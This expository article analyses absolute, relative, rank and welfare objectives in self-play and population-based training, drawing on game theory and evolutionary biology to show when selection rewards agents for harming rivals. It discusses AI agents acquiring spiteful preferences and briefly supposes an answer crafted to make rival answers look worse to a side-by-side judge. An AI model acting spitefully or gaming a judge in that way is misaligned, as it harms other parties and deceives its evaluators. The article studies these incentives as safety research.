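# Absolute, relative and welfare-based objectives in self-play and population-based training

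## How self-play and population-based training score and select agents

Self-play trains a program to play a game by having it play against copies of itself. It needs no expert opponents or recorded games, and the opposition improves as fast as the learner. Population-based training (PBT) trains many versions of a program side by side, and at intervals weaker versions copy the weights and settings of stronger ones. Developers have often combined the two, so that members of a population play one another and their results decide which of them continue. The combination has produced programs that beat strong human players at video games. It also means that an agent (a program that acts in an environment and learns from the results) can survive either by playing better or by making its rivals do worse. How much an agent gains by harming rivals depends on what the developers measure and how they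 use the measurement.

### Self-play and its cycles

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which describes a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, traces self-play back to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that IBM researchers developed in 1992. AlphaGo and AlphaZero later used self-play to reach superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, and OpenAI Five used it to play the team video game Dota 2.

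In a typical round of self-play, the current neural network plays both sides of a game. The game's rules award each side points, called its payoff. The learning algorithm converts the payoff into a training reward, the number it tries to increase, and adjusts the network's weights in small gradient steps to make actions that led to a high reward more likely. The updated network then plays itself again. In Go, the payoff is a win or a loss, and the training reward can be the same. In games with thousands of actions before the result, developers usually add smaller rewards for useful events along the way.

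A network that trains only against its latest version may lose the ability to beat earlier ones. DeepMind illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that favours rock is replaced by one that favours paper, then scissors, and eventually rock again, without progress. The standard remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent trains against a mixture of all its past versions. In two-player zero-sum games (where one side's gain equals the other's loss), the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. League training extends this idea by keeping a pool of past and present agents with different roles.

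### Training reward and fitness

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard et al., 2017) introduced PBT to tune hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that govern how a network learns. A population of networks trains in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters, and each repeats the same cycle. The network takes a number of gradient steps on its training reward, and an evaluation then gives it a fitness, the number used to compare members of the population. If enough training has passed since its last change, the network may "exploit" by replacing its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better member. It then "explores" by randomly altering the copied hyperparameters, and gradient training resumes.

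The gradient steps form an inner loop, and the copying and altering form a slower outer loop. The two loops can optimize different objectives. Jaderberg and colleagues give a toy case in which the fitness, 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), is highest when both parameters are zero. The inner loop can only maximize a surrogate, 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²), whose weights h are hyperparameters. A worker that starts at θ = (0.9, 0.9) with h = (1, 0) shrinks θ₀ but leaves θ₁ unchanged, so its fitness stalls at about 0.4. The outer loop uses the true fitness, so copying and altering workers can raise fitness beyond the point where gradient descent on the surrogate stops.

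In the 2017 population-based training experiments, each network's fitness depended only on its own performance, measured as average points per episode on Atari games and similar tasks, or as translation quality on validation text. The method compared networks only to decide which ones should copy others.

The outer loop is also greedy, because it spreads whatever raises measured fitness at the moment of comparison. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that PBT can therefore end up with worse networks than good hand-made schedules give, since those schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training and the benefit comes late.

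### Elo ratings

Once the members of a population play each other, their developers need some way to turn a heap of match results into one number per agent. A common choice is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. Each agent has a rating R. When agents A and B meet, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)),

which one can read as A's estimated probability of winning. After the match A's rating becomes

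R_A + K (S_A − E_A),

where S_A is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose A is rated 1,000, B is rated 1,100, and K is 10. A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^0.25), or about 0.36. If A wins, it gains 10 × (1 − 0.36) = 6.4 points and moves to 1,006.4, while B falls to 1,093.6. If A loses, it drops only 3.6 points, because its expected score was already low. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019), a study of simulated football, set K at 0.1, a hundredth of the value in this example, because chance played a large part in the matches.

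Since one agent's gain is the other's loss, no match can change the average rating of the population. If every agent learned to score twice as often, the ratings would on average stay where they were. The margin of victory does not count either: Liu and colleagues compute S from the sign of the difference in goals, so that 5–4 earns as much as 1–0. (In their own game this made no difference, because a match ended at the first goal.)

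A single number per agent also cannot represent a cycle. Among ten football teams that Liu and colleagues trained by various methods, team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. Elo ranked B first and A fifth, and so wrongly predicted that B would do better than A when the two played each other. An agent's rating therefore depends partly on which other agents are in the pool. Liu and colleagues note that a rock player in a rock-paper-scissors tournament rises in the rankings if someone adds more scissors players.

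### The outer loop in Capture the Flag and football

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents on a Capture the Flag mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map. The team with more flag captures wins, and players can "tag" opponents to send them back to their base. Agents learned nothing when their only training reward was the game's result, a single +1, 0 or −1 after 4,500 actions. Each agent therefore received an internal reward, with a weight for each of 13 game events, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent, or a capture by the other team. The inner loop trained the agent on this internal reward, and the outer loop adjusted the weights, using the probability of winning as fitness.

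The outer loop periodically paired each agent with another and used Elo ratings to estimate the chance that a team made up only of the first would beat a team made up only of the second. If an agent's estimated win probability was below 70%, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's policy (the network that chooses its actions), internal reward and hyperparameters. Read literally, this threshold excludes very little, because the weaker agent's win probability is never above 50%, so any agent rated below its partner would have copied it. Each inherited value then had a 5% chance of shifting up or down by 20%, and the agent could not change again for 1,000 games. Matchmaking also used Elo ratings and favoured players of similar skill, with probabilities that followed a bell curve centred on an even chance of winning, so that results stayed uncertain enough to learn from.

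The finished agents won more often than strong human players, and a team of two humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents. Early in training, the agents' rewards gave a large weight to picking up the opposing flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. Selection for winning had strengthened the parts of the training reward that depend on how the opponents fare. An opposing capture cancels one of a player's own, so a sensible player should care about both, and the change is no sign of spite. It is direct evidence that an outer loop can change what the inner loop trains agents to pursue, without any developer deciding on the new values.

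The football agents were trained in the same way, with Elo as the explicit measure of fitness. Liu and colleagues kept a population of 32 agents and drew four at random for each two-against-two match. The training reward was a weighted sum of goals scored, goals conceded, the player's speed towards the ball and the ball's speed towards the opposing goal. An agent became eligible for replacement after processing two billion frames of play, and again after each further 400 million. The algorithm then compared it with another agent chosen at random. If the eligible agent's expected win rate against the other was below 0.47 (a deficit of about 21 Elo points), it copied the other's network weights and, with probability 0.5 each, its hyperparameters. Each hyperparameter then had a 10% chance of mutating.

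The weight on the penalty for conceding a goal also changed during training. It fell towards zero at first and rose again late, as agents learned to score before they learned to defend. Passes of more than ten metres became common, although agents were not rewarded for passing itself. Liu and colleagues say that the win rate against other agents was the objective they cared about, so they treated relative success as the aim itself rather than a proxy for something else.

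### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar relies on matchmaking, while the other two systems rely on copying. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that every agent started from a network that had learned to imitate human games. Reinforcement learning then trained each agent to maximise its win rate against a mixture of opponents, and the agents differed mainly in that mixture.

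The league had three main agents, one for each StarCraft faction. They trained against themselves and past players, and played most often against the opponents that beat them most often. Three "main exploiters" played only the current main agents to find their weaknesses, while six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the whole league. Agents periodically added copies of themselves to the pool, and the exploiters could then restart from the imitation network. After 44 days the league had created almost 900 distinct players, and the final main agents ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official server.

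In smaller test runs, main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters, which are designed to beat one particular opponent, raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. In another comparison, plain self-play gave a high Elo rating but more forgetting, which is a reason not to judge agents by rating alone. DeepMind concluded that playing to win is insufficient because a strong player also needs partners trained to expose its flaws.

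### Self-play between language models

Much of the self-play work of 2025 and 2026 concerns large language models, and often uses games to improve their reasoning. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one model played both seats of tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation game. The only reward was the final win, loss or draw. Because the first player often has an advantage, the method keeps a running average of results for each game and seat, and the model learns from the difference between its result and that average. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps. With it, the average score of a small model (Qwen3-4B-Base) on eight reasoning benchmarks that contain none of the games rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

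*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to 29 families of zero-sum games, most of which a language model wrote. When a single model plays both sides of a zero-sum game, its average result is zero however well it plays, so training cannot improve it. The method therefore treats one seat as the learner and the other as part of the environment, then swaps the roles and adds the two gradients, so that the model trains to beat itself from both seats. Most of the benchmark gain came from imitation before self-play began. Imitating a larger model's games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on a set of 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play then raised it to 64.9.

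These two methods have an inner loop but no population, so no agent is eliminated or copies another, and the competitive pressure comes from the training reward. That pressure applies even to negotiation, a genre in Li and colleagues' collection of games in which two sides bargain over resources they value differently. Both sides can normally gain by trading, but the scoring turns every negotiation into a win for one side and a loss for the other, or a draw.

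Some methods called self-play are less adversarial. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model both writes tasks and solves them, and a single update combines the losses from the two roles. *SPADE* (2026) describes a similar scheme that rewards the problem-writing role for problems the solver sometimes, but not always, solves, so that role gets no reward for making the solver fail every time.

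### The proposal to select on absolute performance

In September 2023 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with catastrophic conflict between AI systems, published *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, which lists changes to training that might prevent one cause of such conflict. For environments in which candidate models interact, the paper suggests "selecting models based on absolute, rather than relative, performance". It defines an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, the agent is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. By this definition, an agent that punishes a cheat to deter the next one is not spiteful, but an agent that values the cheat's loss for its own sake is.

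A spiteful agent counts the other side's losses as gains. This makes conflict less bad for it and winning more valuable, so it is more likely to choose a destructive fight over a settlement. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents tend to preserve them, so a reduction in spite might last even if developers fail to give the system the goals they intended.

They argue against relative selection because, if the agent with the highest fitness survives, an agent can directly improve its chances by lowering everyone else's fitness. They present this as one of several possible sources of spite. They think reducing spite is only "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative", and one possible downside they name is that rivals may offer worse terms to an agent they see as less spiteful.

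The change Macé and colleagues suggest would have no effect in a zero-sum game such as tic-tac-toe. One player's payoff in such a game is always the negative of the other's, so subtracting the opponent's points just doubles the player's own, and the two ways of scoring rank every outcome identically. For these games, they suggest switching to tasks that train the same capabilities without rewarding harm to an opponent. They make an exception for schemes such as Debate, where the contest between two AI systems is part of a method for keeping them honest.

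## Absolute, relative, rank and welfare objectives told apart

Many games are not zero-sum. Two bargainers can both profit from a deal, and two drivers can both lose from a crash. In these general-sum games it matters whether a player's score includes anyone else's points, and a single formula covers most of the possibilities. If two players earn payoffs π₁ and π₂, let player 1 maximise

U₁ = π₁ + λπ₂,

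while player 2 maximises π₂ + λπ₁. The number λ is the weight that each player's objective puts on the other's payoff. A weight of 0 gives the absolute objective, which counts only the player's own points. A weight of −1 gives the relative objective, the difference between the two payoffs, and a weight of +1 gives the welfare objective, their sum. A developer can choose one weight for the training reward and another for the fitness.

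Rank-based objectives such as win rate lie outside this family, because they depend only on which payoff is larger.

Economists have long used such a weight. In *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, Milchtaich (2012) credits it to Francis Edgeworth, who wrote of a "coefficient of effective sympathy" in 1881. Biologists use the same formula for relatives, with λ equal to the relatedness between them (0.5 for full siblings).

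Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, applied the formula to a language model that negotiated with a copy of itself. The two players divide some books, hats and balls, which they value differently, and both score 0 if they fail to agree. Liao and colleagues trained versions of the model with weights of 0, 1 and −1 on the other player's points. Suppose a deal is worth 6 points to one player and 7 to the other. With a weight of 0, both should accept it, and with a weight of 1, each scores 13. With a weight of −1, the player with 6 points scores −1 and would do better to refuse. The same is true of every unequal deal, because the player with fewer points always scores below 0.

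### Two firms under each objective

A standard model from economics shows what the weight does to behaviour. Two firms make the same product at no cost. They choose their outputs, q₁ and q₂, at the same time, and the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂, so each firm lowers the price for both when it produces more. Firm 1's payoff is its profit,

π₁ = q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂),

and its objective is therefore

U₁ = (q₁ + λq₂)(12 − q₁ − q₂).

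When firm 1 raises its output slightly, U₁ changes at the rate 12 − 2q₁ − (1 + λ)q₂. Setting this to zero gives the firm's best output for any output of its rival:

q₁ = (12 − (1 + λ)q₂) / 2.

In a symmetric equilibrium both firms choose the same q, and neither can do better by changing it alone. Solving for q gives

q = 12 / (3 + λ),

and a profit of 144(1 + λ)/(3 + λ)² for each firm.

| Objective | λ | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
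|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | −1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly relative | −½ | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.5 |
| Absolute | 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Partly welfare | +½ | 3.4 | 5.1 | 17.6 |
| Welfare | +1 | 3 | 6 | 18 |

Matsumura, Matsushima and Cato (2009), in *Relative Performance and R&D Competition*, derive the same outputs for weights strictly between −1 and 1, though they write the weight with the opposite sign. They equate the relative end of the scale with perfect competition and the welfare end with monopoly. They note that a firm may care about relative profit because of how its managers are paid or because of emotion. The formula is the same in both cases, so a negative weight in an agent's objective does not by itself show that the agent is spiteful.

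Firms with a relative objective end up with nothing because each can get ahead of the other by producing more. At the absolute equilibrium, each firm produces 4 and earns 16. If firm 1 raises its output to 6, the price falls from 4 to 2, so firm 1 earns 12 and its rival earns 8. Firm 1 loses 4 points to make its rival lose 8, which is payoff spite, or giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another's. The move is a mistake under the absolute objective, but under the relative objective it takes firm 1 from level to 4 points ahead.

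At outputs of 4 each, firm 1 is already at the top of its own profit curve, where the curve is flat, so a slight increase in output barely changes its profit. The same increase lowers the rival's profit by about 4 points per unit of output. Even a small negative weight on the rival's profit therefore leads firms to produce more. With λ = −0.1, each firm produces about 4.14 instead of 4.

With a weight of −1 the objective separates into two parts:

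π₁ − π₂ = (12q₁ − q₁²) − (12q₂ − q₂²).

Firm 1 controls only the part that contains q₁, which is largest at q₁ = 6. Producing 6 is therefore its best choice whatever the rival does, and the same holds for the rival. When both produce 6, each has a relative score of zero, the same as when each produced 4 and earned 16, so the relative score does not reflect the lost profit.

A firm with an absolute objective has no reason to give up profit to harm its rival, but it will still harm the rival when doing so raises its own profit. If both firms produce 3 and firm 1 has an absolute objective, its best response is to raise output to 4.5. Its profit then rises from 18 to 20.25, while its rival's falls from 18 to 13.5.

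### What the welfare objective leaves open

The welfare objective does not specify how to divide the total. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) proves, for any number of firms in this kind of market, that joint profit depends only on total output. In the example, joint profit peaks at 36 when total output is 6. Outputs of 3 and 3 give each firm 18, while outputs of 6 and 0 give one firm 36 and the other nothing. A developer who cares about the division needs another aggregate, such as the payoff of the worst-off player.

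A welfare objective also depends on whose welfare it counts. The sum here includes only the players, and the people who buy the product are not players. Economists measure the buyers' benefit as the most they would have paid minus what they do pay. In this game it is half the square of total output, which is 72 under the relative objective, 32 under the absolute and 18 under the welfare objective. Matsumura and colleagues add this benefit to profits when they judge social welfare. The totals are then 72, 64 and 54, which reverses the ranking by profits alone. Spite between firms can therefore benefit their customers, and a welfare objective that leaves out affected parties can reward the players for cooperating at those parties' expense.

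A higher weight can also leave the players themselves worse off. In the example, each firm's profit rises steadily as λ goes from −1 to 1, but Milchtaich describes a similar market, with a different price curve, that has two symmetric equilibria. At the lower-output equilibrium, more weight on the rival's profit leads both firms to produce less and earn more. At the higher-output equilibrium, a small increase in the weight leads both to produce more and earn less.

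The reason is that the high-output equilibrium is unstable. In Milchtaich's definition, a strategy is stable if players who switch one by one to a slightly different strategy lose on average. He proves that, under some technical conditions, gradually increasing the weight cannot reduce payoffs in a symmetric game as long as the strategies stay stable. We cannot infer from this what a particular training method will do. He also shows that altruism can still make everyone worse off when strategies are stable under one standard model of evolution, in which strategies with above-average payoffs become more common.

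Relative objectives can also have useful effects. In a model by Matsumura and colleagues, two firms invest in lowering their production costs before choosing their outputs. Investment was lowest at λ = −⅓ and rose towards both ends of the scale. A firm that produces more gains more from each reduction in cost, and firms with strongly relative objectives produce a lot. So a player that wants to get ahead may improve itself as well as harm its rival, and the balance depends on which is easier.

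### Zero-sum games and ranks

The absolute and relative objectives agree not only in zero-sum games but in every two-player constant-sum game, where the payoffs always add up to some fixed number c. Since π₂ = c − π₁, the general objective becomes

π₁ + λ(c − π₁) = (1 − λ)π₁ + λc.

For any weight λ below 1, this is a positive multiple of the player's own payoff plus a constant, so it ranks all outcomes in the same order as π₁. It also ranks all gambles between outcomes in the same order, because their expected values are scaled and shifted in the same way. At λ = −1 the objective is 2π₁ − c. At λ = 1 it is c for every outcome, so a welfare objective gives the players nothing to learn from.

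Scoring players only by who earned more makes every two-player game constant-sum, whatever the original payoffs. The higher earner scores 1 and the other scores 0, or each scores ½ if their payoffs are equal, so the scores always add up to 1. In the two-firm game, joint profit at the equilibria above ranges from 0 to 36, but under this scoring no outcome is better for both firms than any other, so they have nothing to gain from an agreement. The relative objective has the same effect, since π₁ − π₂ and π₂ − π₁ always add up to zero.

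Rank and relative payoff still differ, because rank scoring ignores the margin of a win. Suppose again that both firms produce 4. If firm 1 produces 4.1 instead, it earns 15.99 and its rival earns 15.6. Under rank scoring, this win is worth as much as the win from producing 6, and firm 1 gives up only 0.01 of profit to get it. But the rival can respond by producing slightly more, and neither firm is safe from being overtaken until both produce 6. An output of 6 beats any other output, so the rank-based objective leads to the same equilibrium as the relative one, with no profit for either firm.

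Even in a constant-sum game, rank can disagree with the absolute objective when margins vary. A card player who wins one chip in 60% of games and loses ten in the other 40% finishes ahead in most games but loses 3.4 chips per game on average. The proof above does not cover win rate, because win rate is not a weighted sum of payoffs.

### More than two players

With N players, Milchtaich writes the objective as a player's own payoff plus λ times the sum of everyone else's. A relative objective usually compares a player with the average of the others, which makes λ equal to −1/(N − 1). In a population of 30, as in the Capture the Flag experiment, λ would be −1/29. This is one reason population size affects the incentive for spite. A developer could also compare each agent with its best rival or with one particular rival. Matsumura and colleagues found that all three versions give the same results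 in their model, where the firms are identical. The results could differ in a population of unequal agents, since an agent compared only with the leader gains nothing by harming anyone else.

Brandt, Fischer and colleagues (2008), in *Ranking Games*, study games in which players care only about where they finish. With two players these games are always zero-sum, but with more players they need not be. One player may be content with second place while another regards it as a defeat, so the total satisfaction depends on who finishes where. (If a developer gives everyone the same number of points for each place, and there are no ties, the total stays constant.)

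One of their examples also shows that a rank objective can give a player no reason to harm or spare another. Alice, Bob and Charlie simultaneously decide whether to raise a hand. Alice wins if the number of raised hands is odd, Bob wins if it is two, and Charlie wins if it is zero. If only Bob raises his hand, Alice wins. Charlie could make Bob win instead by raising his own hand, but he loses either way, so he has no reason to prefer either outcome. Under an absolute objective, a player who can no longer win would still care about any points left to earn, so they might avoid an attack that would lose them points.

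### When a comparison creates an incentive to harm

Not every comparison between agents gives them a reason to harm each other. Two conditions must hold together: the scoring compares an agent with those it plays, and the agent can change their scores. Suppose that agent 1's fitness F depends on its own payoff and on agent 2's. If agent 1 slightly changes some aspect a of its behaviour, its fitness changes at the rate

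dF/da = (∂F/∂π₁)(dπ₁/da) + (∂F/∂π₂)(dπ₂/da).

The last term contains the incentive to harm. It is a product, so it is zero if agent 2's payoff has no effect on agent 1's fitness, or if agent 1's behaviour has no effect on agent 2's payoff. A rank-based objective changes in jumps, but the same two conditions apply.

Both conditions hold in an ordinary round-robin tournament, where every entry plays every other and the organisers rank them by total points. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld imagines such a tournament for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or exploit each other. In his version, a player can occasionally subtract 100 points from its opponent's score without losing any points itself, and the opponent cannot detect it.

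If the organisers paid people in proportion to the points their entries earned, nobody would have a reason to use this option. If the organisers reward rank, an entry should always use it, because the loss may push the opponent below it in the final table. It should even give up a few of its own points to do so. The secrecy matters because an opponent that does not know about a punishment cannot respond to it, which rules out deterrence.

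Oesterheld guesses that the problem is fairly minor in the simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments run so far, because these offer few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself. He expects complex games to offer more. His remedy is to divide the entries into two pools that play each other but are ranked separately, so that opponents are never ranked against each other.

He also describes a separate problem, that prizes for the top places reward risk. Suppose one strategy has a 10% chance of scoring 100 points and coming first, and a 90% chance of scoring nothing and coming last. Another reliably scores 90 points and finishes between tenth and twentieth. The risky strategy averages only 10 points, but it is the only one with any chance of a prize. Because this incentive depends only on comparing results, it would exist even if every entry played alone and could not influence the others.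 Dividing the entries into pools would not remove it. A relative objective does not create this incentive if selection uses the average difference in points, because a lucky result then counts for no more than its size.

### Comparisons between agents that never meet

Evolution strategies are a family of training methods that make many slightly altered copies of a network, test each copy, and move the network's weights towards the copies that did best. Developers often replace the test scores with ranks, so that one extreme result does not dominate the update. A copy's fitness then depends only on how its score compares with the others'. But if each copy is tested in its own separate environment, it cannot affect the others' scores, so the ranking does not reward harming them. The same was true of the Atari experiments with population-based training, where each network played its own game.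 If the copies played one another, a copy could improve its rank by lowering the others' scores.

Group-relative scoring of language models is a similar case. The developer samples several answers to the same question, rewards each one, and subtracts the group's average reward from each. If two of four answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1 point, the correct ones score +½ and the wrong ones −½. This resembles a relative objective in that a correct answer scores more when the others are wrong, but the best way to score well is still to answer correctly. The model writes each answer separately, and nothing in one answer can make another right or wrong. The average therefore acts as a fixed standard for each answer, apart from that answer's own small share in it.

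That conclusion depends on how the grading works. If a judge read all the answers side by side, one answer could contain text designed to make the others look worse. If the members of the group were players in the same game, subtracting their average payoff from each player's payoff would give the relative objective.

### OpenAI Five's zero-sum reward

OpenAI Five meets both conditions by design. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's bases. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a reward for useful events during the game as well as for victory. Each hero receives 5 points when its team wins, plus 0.006 for every unit of gold it gains, 0.002 for every unit of experience, and up to 2 for recovering its health.

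Only one team can win, but both can collect gold and experience. Early in the game, about 830 units of gold earn a hero as much reward as a victory, so two teams could score well by leaving each other alone. To stop agents from "finding positive-sum situations" like this, the developers subtract the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward (OpenAI, 2018).

This gives the enemy team's total reward a weight of −1. If an enemy hero gains 100 gold, it earns 0.6 points, which raises the average enemy reward by 0.12. Each of the five heroes on the other side loses that amount, for a total of 0.6. A team therefore gains as much from stopping an enemy from collecting 100 gold as from collecting 100 gold itself.

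Within a team, the weight is positive. A setting called "team spirit", written τ, replaces part of each hero's own reward with the team's average:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄,

where ρᵢ is the hero's own reward and ρ̄ is the average of the five. In terms of the λ family, each teammate's reward has a weight of τ/(5 − 4τ) relative to the hero's own. At τ = 0 the weight is 0, at τ = ½ it is about 0.17, and at τ = 1 it is 1, the full welfare objective. Berner and colleagues wanted heroes to play for the whole team, but found that a lower setting gave clearer feedback early in training, when each hero was still learning to fight.

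The subtraction gives each team a reason to harm the other, but Dota 2 already gives them one because one team's victory is the other's defeat. The developers had added rewards that both teams could collect at once, and the subtraction made those rewards match the game's win-or-lose structure. In the two-firm market, or in a negotiation where both sides can profit, the same subtraction would create a conflict that is absent from the original payoffs.

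## Spite in small populations

The weight of −1/(N − 1) that comes from comparing each agent with the average of the others also appears in evolutionary biology. Biologists derived it while asking whether natural selection could favour an animal that harms others at a cost to itself. Their models predict how much harm animals will do in a population of a given size. Biologists still disagree about whether to call that harm spite, and the disagreement affects what the models imply for trained agents.

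### Hamilton's rule and negative relatedness

An animal that helps its sister at some cost to itself may still pass on more copies of its genes, because its sister carries many of the same ones. The biologist W. D. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, built this idea into a mathematical model. He gave the name inclusive fitness to an individual's own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of others, weighted by how closely related they are. Selection favours a behaviour if

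−C + RB > 0,

where C is the cost to the actor, B is the benefit to the recipient, and R is the relatedness between them. Biologists call this Hamilton's rule. Full sisters have a relatedness of ½, so helping a sister pays if she gains more than twice what the helper loses.

Biological spite lowers the lifetime fitness of both the actor and the victim. The cost C is then positive and the benefit B is negative, so RB − C can exceed zero only if R is negative too. R can be negative because it measures relatedness relative to a reference population. It is positive if the recipient is more likely than a random member of that population to carry the actor's gene, and negative if the recipient is less likely to.

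In 1970 Hamilton argued that everyone is negatively related to everyone else if the reference population includes the actor. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, set out the calculation. Let Q be the probability that the actor shares a gene with another random member of a population of N. A random draw from the whole population picks the actor itself with probability 1/N, and the actor certainly shares its own genes. The average probability of sharing is therefore

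Q̄ = 1/N + (N − 1)Q/N.

Relatedness is (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄). The numerator works out at −(1 − Q)/N and the denominator at (N − 1)(1 − Q)/N, which leaves

R = −1/(N − 1).

Since Q cancels out, the answer does not depend on how similar the population's members are. In a population of 5, relatedness is −¼, so by this version of the rule an act that harms the actor by 1 unit must harm the victim by more than 4. In a population of 30, it must harm the victim by more than 29.

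### Schaffer's finite populations

The same fraction appears in game theory without any genetics. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone plays it, no rare alternative can do better and displace it. The original definition assumed an infinite population, in which a single newcomer (the mutant) has no effect on the average payoff of the other players (the residents). *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the definition to populations small enough for a mutant to affect that average.

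Suppose that N − 1 residents play strategy s, one mutant plays m, and everyone plays everyone else once in two-player games. Write π(m, s) for the payoff of m against s. The mutant meets only residents, so it averages π(m, s). Each resident meets the mutant once and other residents N − 2 times, and averages

[π(s, m) + (N − 2)π(s, s)] / (N − 1).

The mutant spreads if its average is the higher of the two. It has no influence on π(s, s), which is what residents earn from one another, so the mutant with the best chance of spreading is the one that maximises

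π(m, s) − π(s, m)/(N − 1).

This is the general objective from the previous section, with λ = −1/(N − 1). A strategy is stable if it is the best reply to itself under this objective. The players need not want to beat anyone, because selecting them by comparison with the average has the same effect.

Suppose N firms meet in pairs in the two-firm market, and an output spreads when it earns more than the average. The stable outputs are then as follows.

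| Population N | λ | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 4.36 | 14.28 |
| 30 | −0.03 | 4.05 | 15.81 |
| Infinite | 0 | 4 | 16 |

With five firms, most of the damage is gone, but some remains. Suppose all five produce 4 and earn 16 per game, and one then switches to 4.36. It earns 15.87 per game, and its opponent in each game earns 14.55. Each of the other four firms meets it only once and still earns 16 in its three other games, so the four average 15.64. The firm that switched earns less than before but more than the others. In a population of 30, the others would average 15.95, so the firm that switched would earn less than they do.

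Schaffer's example was the hawk–dove game, in which animals that want the same resource either fight for it (hawk) or share and give way (dove). Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, quotes Schaffer's finding that the stable strategy plays hawk more often in a finite population than in an infinite one, and more often as the population gets smaller. Suppose two doves split a resource worth 2, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks injure each other and average −4 each. In an infinite population, the stable strategy is to play hawk 20% of the time. The weight −1/(N − 1) raises this to 25% in a population of 10 and 33% in a population of 5. The average payoff is 0.8 in the infinite population and 0.44 in the population of 5.

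Economists have used the same definition to study costly conflict. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) models small sets of countries that can accept a peaceful division of resources or fight. Countries with evolutionarily stable preferences reject some peaceful divisions that they would accept in an ordinary Nash equilibrium. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* models contests with an entry cost. Players enter these contests more often and put in more effort than they would in a Nash equilibrium.

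### When the whole population meets in one game

A game may have more than two players. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, restates Schaffer's condition for N players divided into separate games of equal size, which we can call k. The mutant shares its game with k − 1 others, while the remaining N − k play elsewhere and earn what they would have earned anyway. Selection therefore acts on

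(the mutant's payoff) − [(k − 1)/(N − 1)] × (its co-players' mean payoff),

apart from a constant. The weight on any single co-player is still −1/(N − 1), but the total weight grows with the size of the game. When k = N it is −1, which is the full relative objective, however large the population.

A player in a larger game may be able to harm more rivals at once. In a population of N that plays k-player games, an act that takes b points from one rival lowers the others' average by b/(N − 1), which shrinks as N grows. An act that takes b points from every co-player lowers it by b(k − 1)/(N − 1), which equals b if the whole population is in the game. In that case, an act that takes 1 point from the actor and 2 from everyone else would spread whether the population is 5 or 5,000. A large population size protects against harm aimed at individuals, but not against acts that harm everyone, such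 as spoiling a shared resource.

In the market game, if k firms share each market, the stable output per firm is

12 / (k + (N − k)/(N − 1)).

When N is 5, firms that meet in pairs each earn 14.28, but when all five share one market, each produces 2.4 and the price falls to zero. In that market, five firms with absolute objectives would each have produced 2 and earned 4. With 30 firms in one market, selection again removes all profit, but firms with absolute objectives would have earned only 0.15 each. In a single market, the weight does not shrink as N grows, but the loss it can cause depends on how much the firms would have earned without it.

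Ireland also studies bidding contests in which even the losers pay their bids, and finds that stable behaviour leads bidders to spend more in total than the prize is worth.

Ireland questions, though, whether beating the average is enough for a mutant to succeed. Suppose four players are in two separate two-player games. The mutant earns −1 and reduces its co-player to −10, while the two players in the other game earn 2 each. The three residents average −2, so the mutant succeeds by Schaffer's condition. But players who earn 2 have no obvious reason to copy one who lost money. Ireland therefore adds a condition that a mutant must at least break even before others copy it. In markets where fixed costs would otherwise push firms into losses, this condition stops the process at zero profit. The prediction depends on how individuals are replaced as well as on how many there are.

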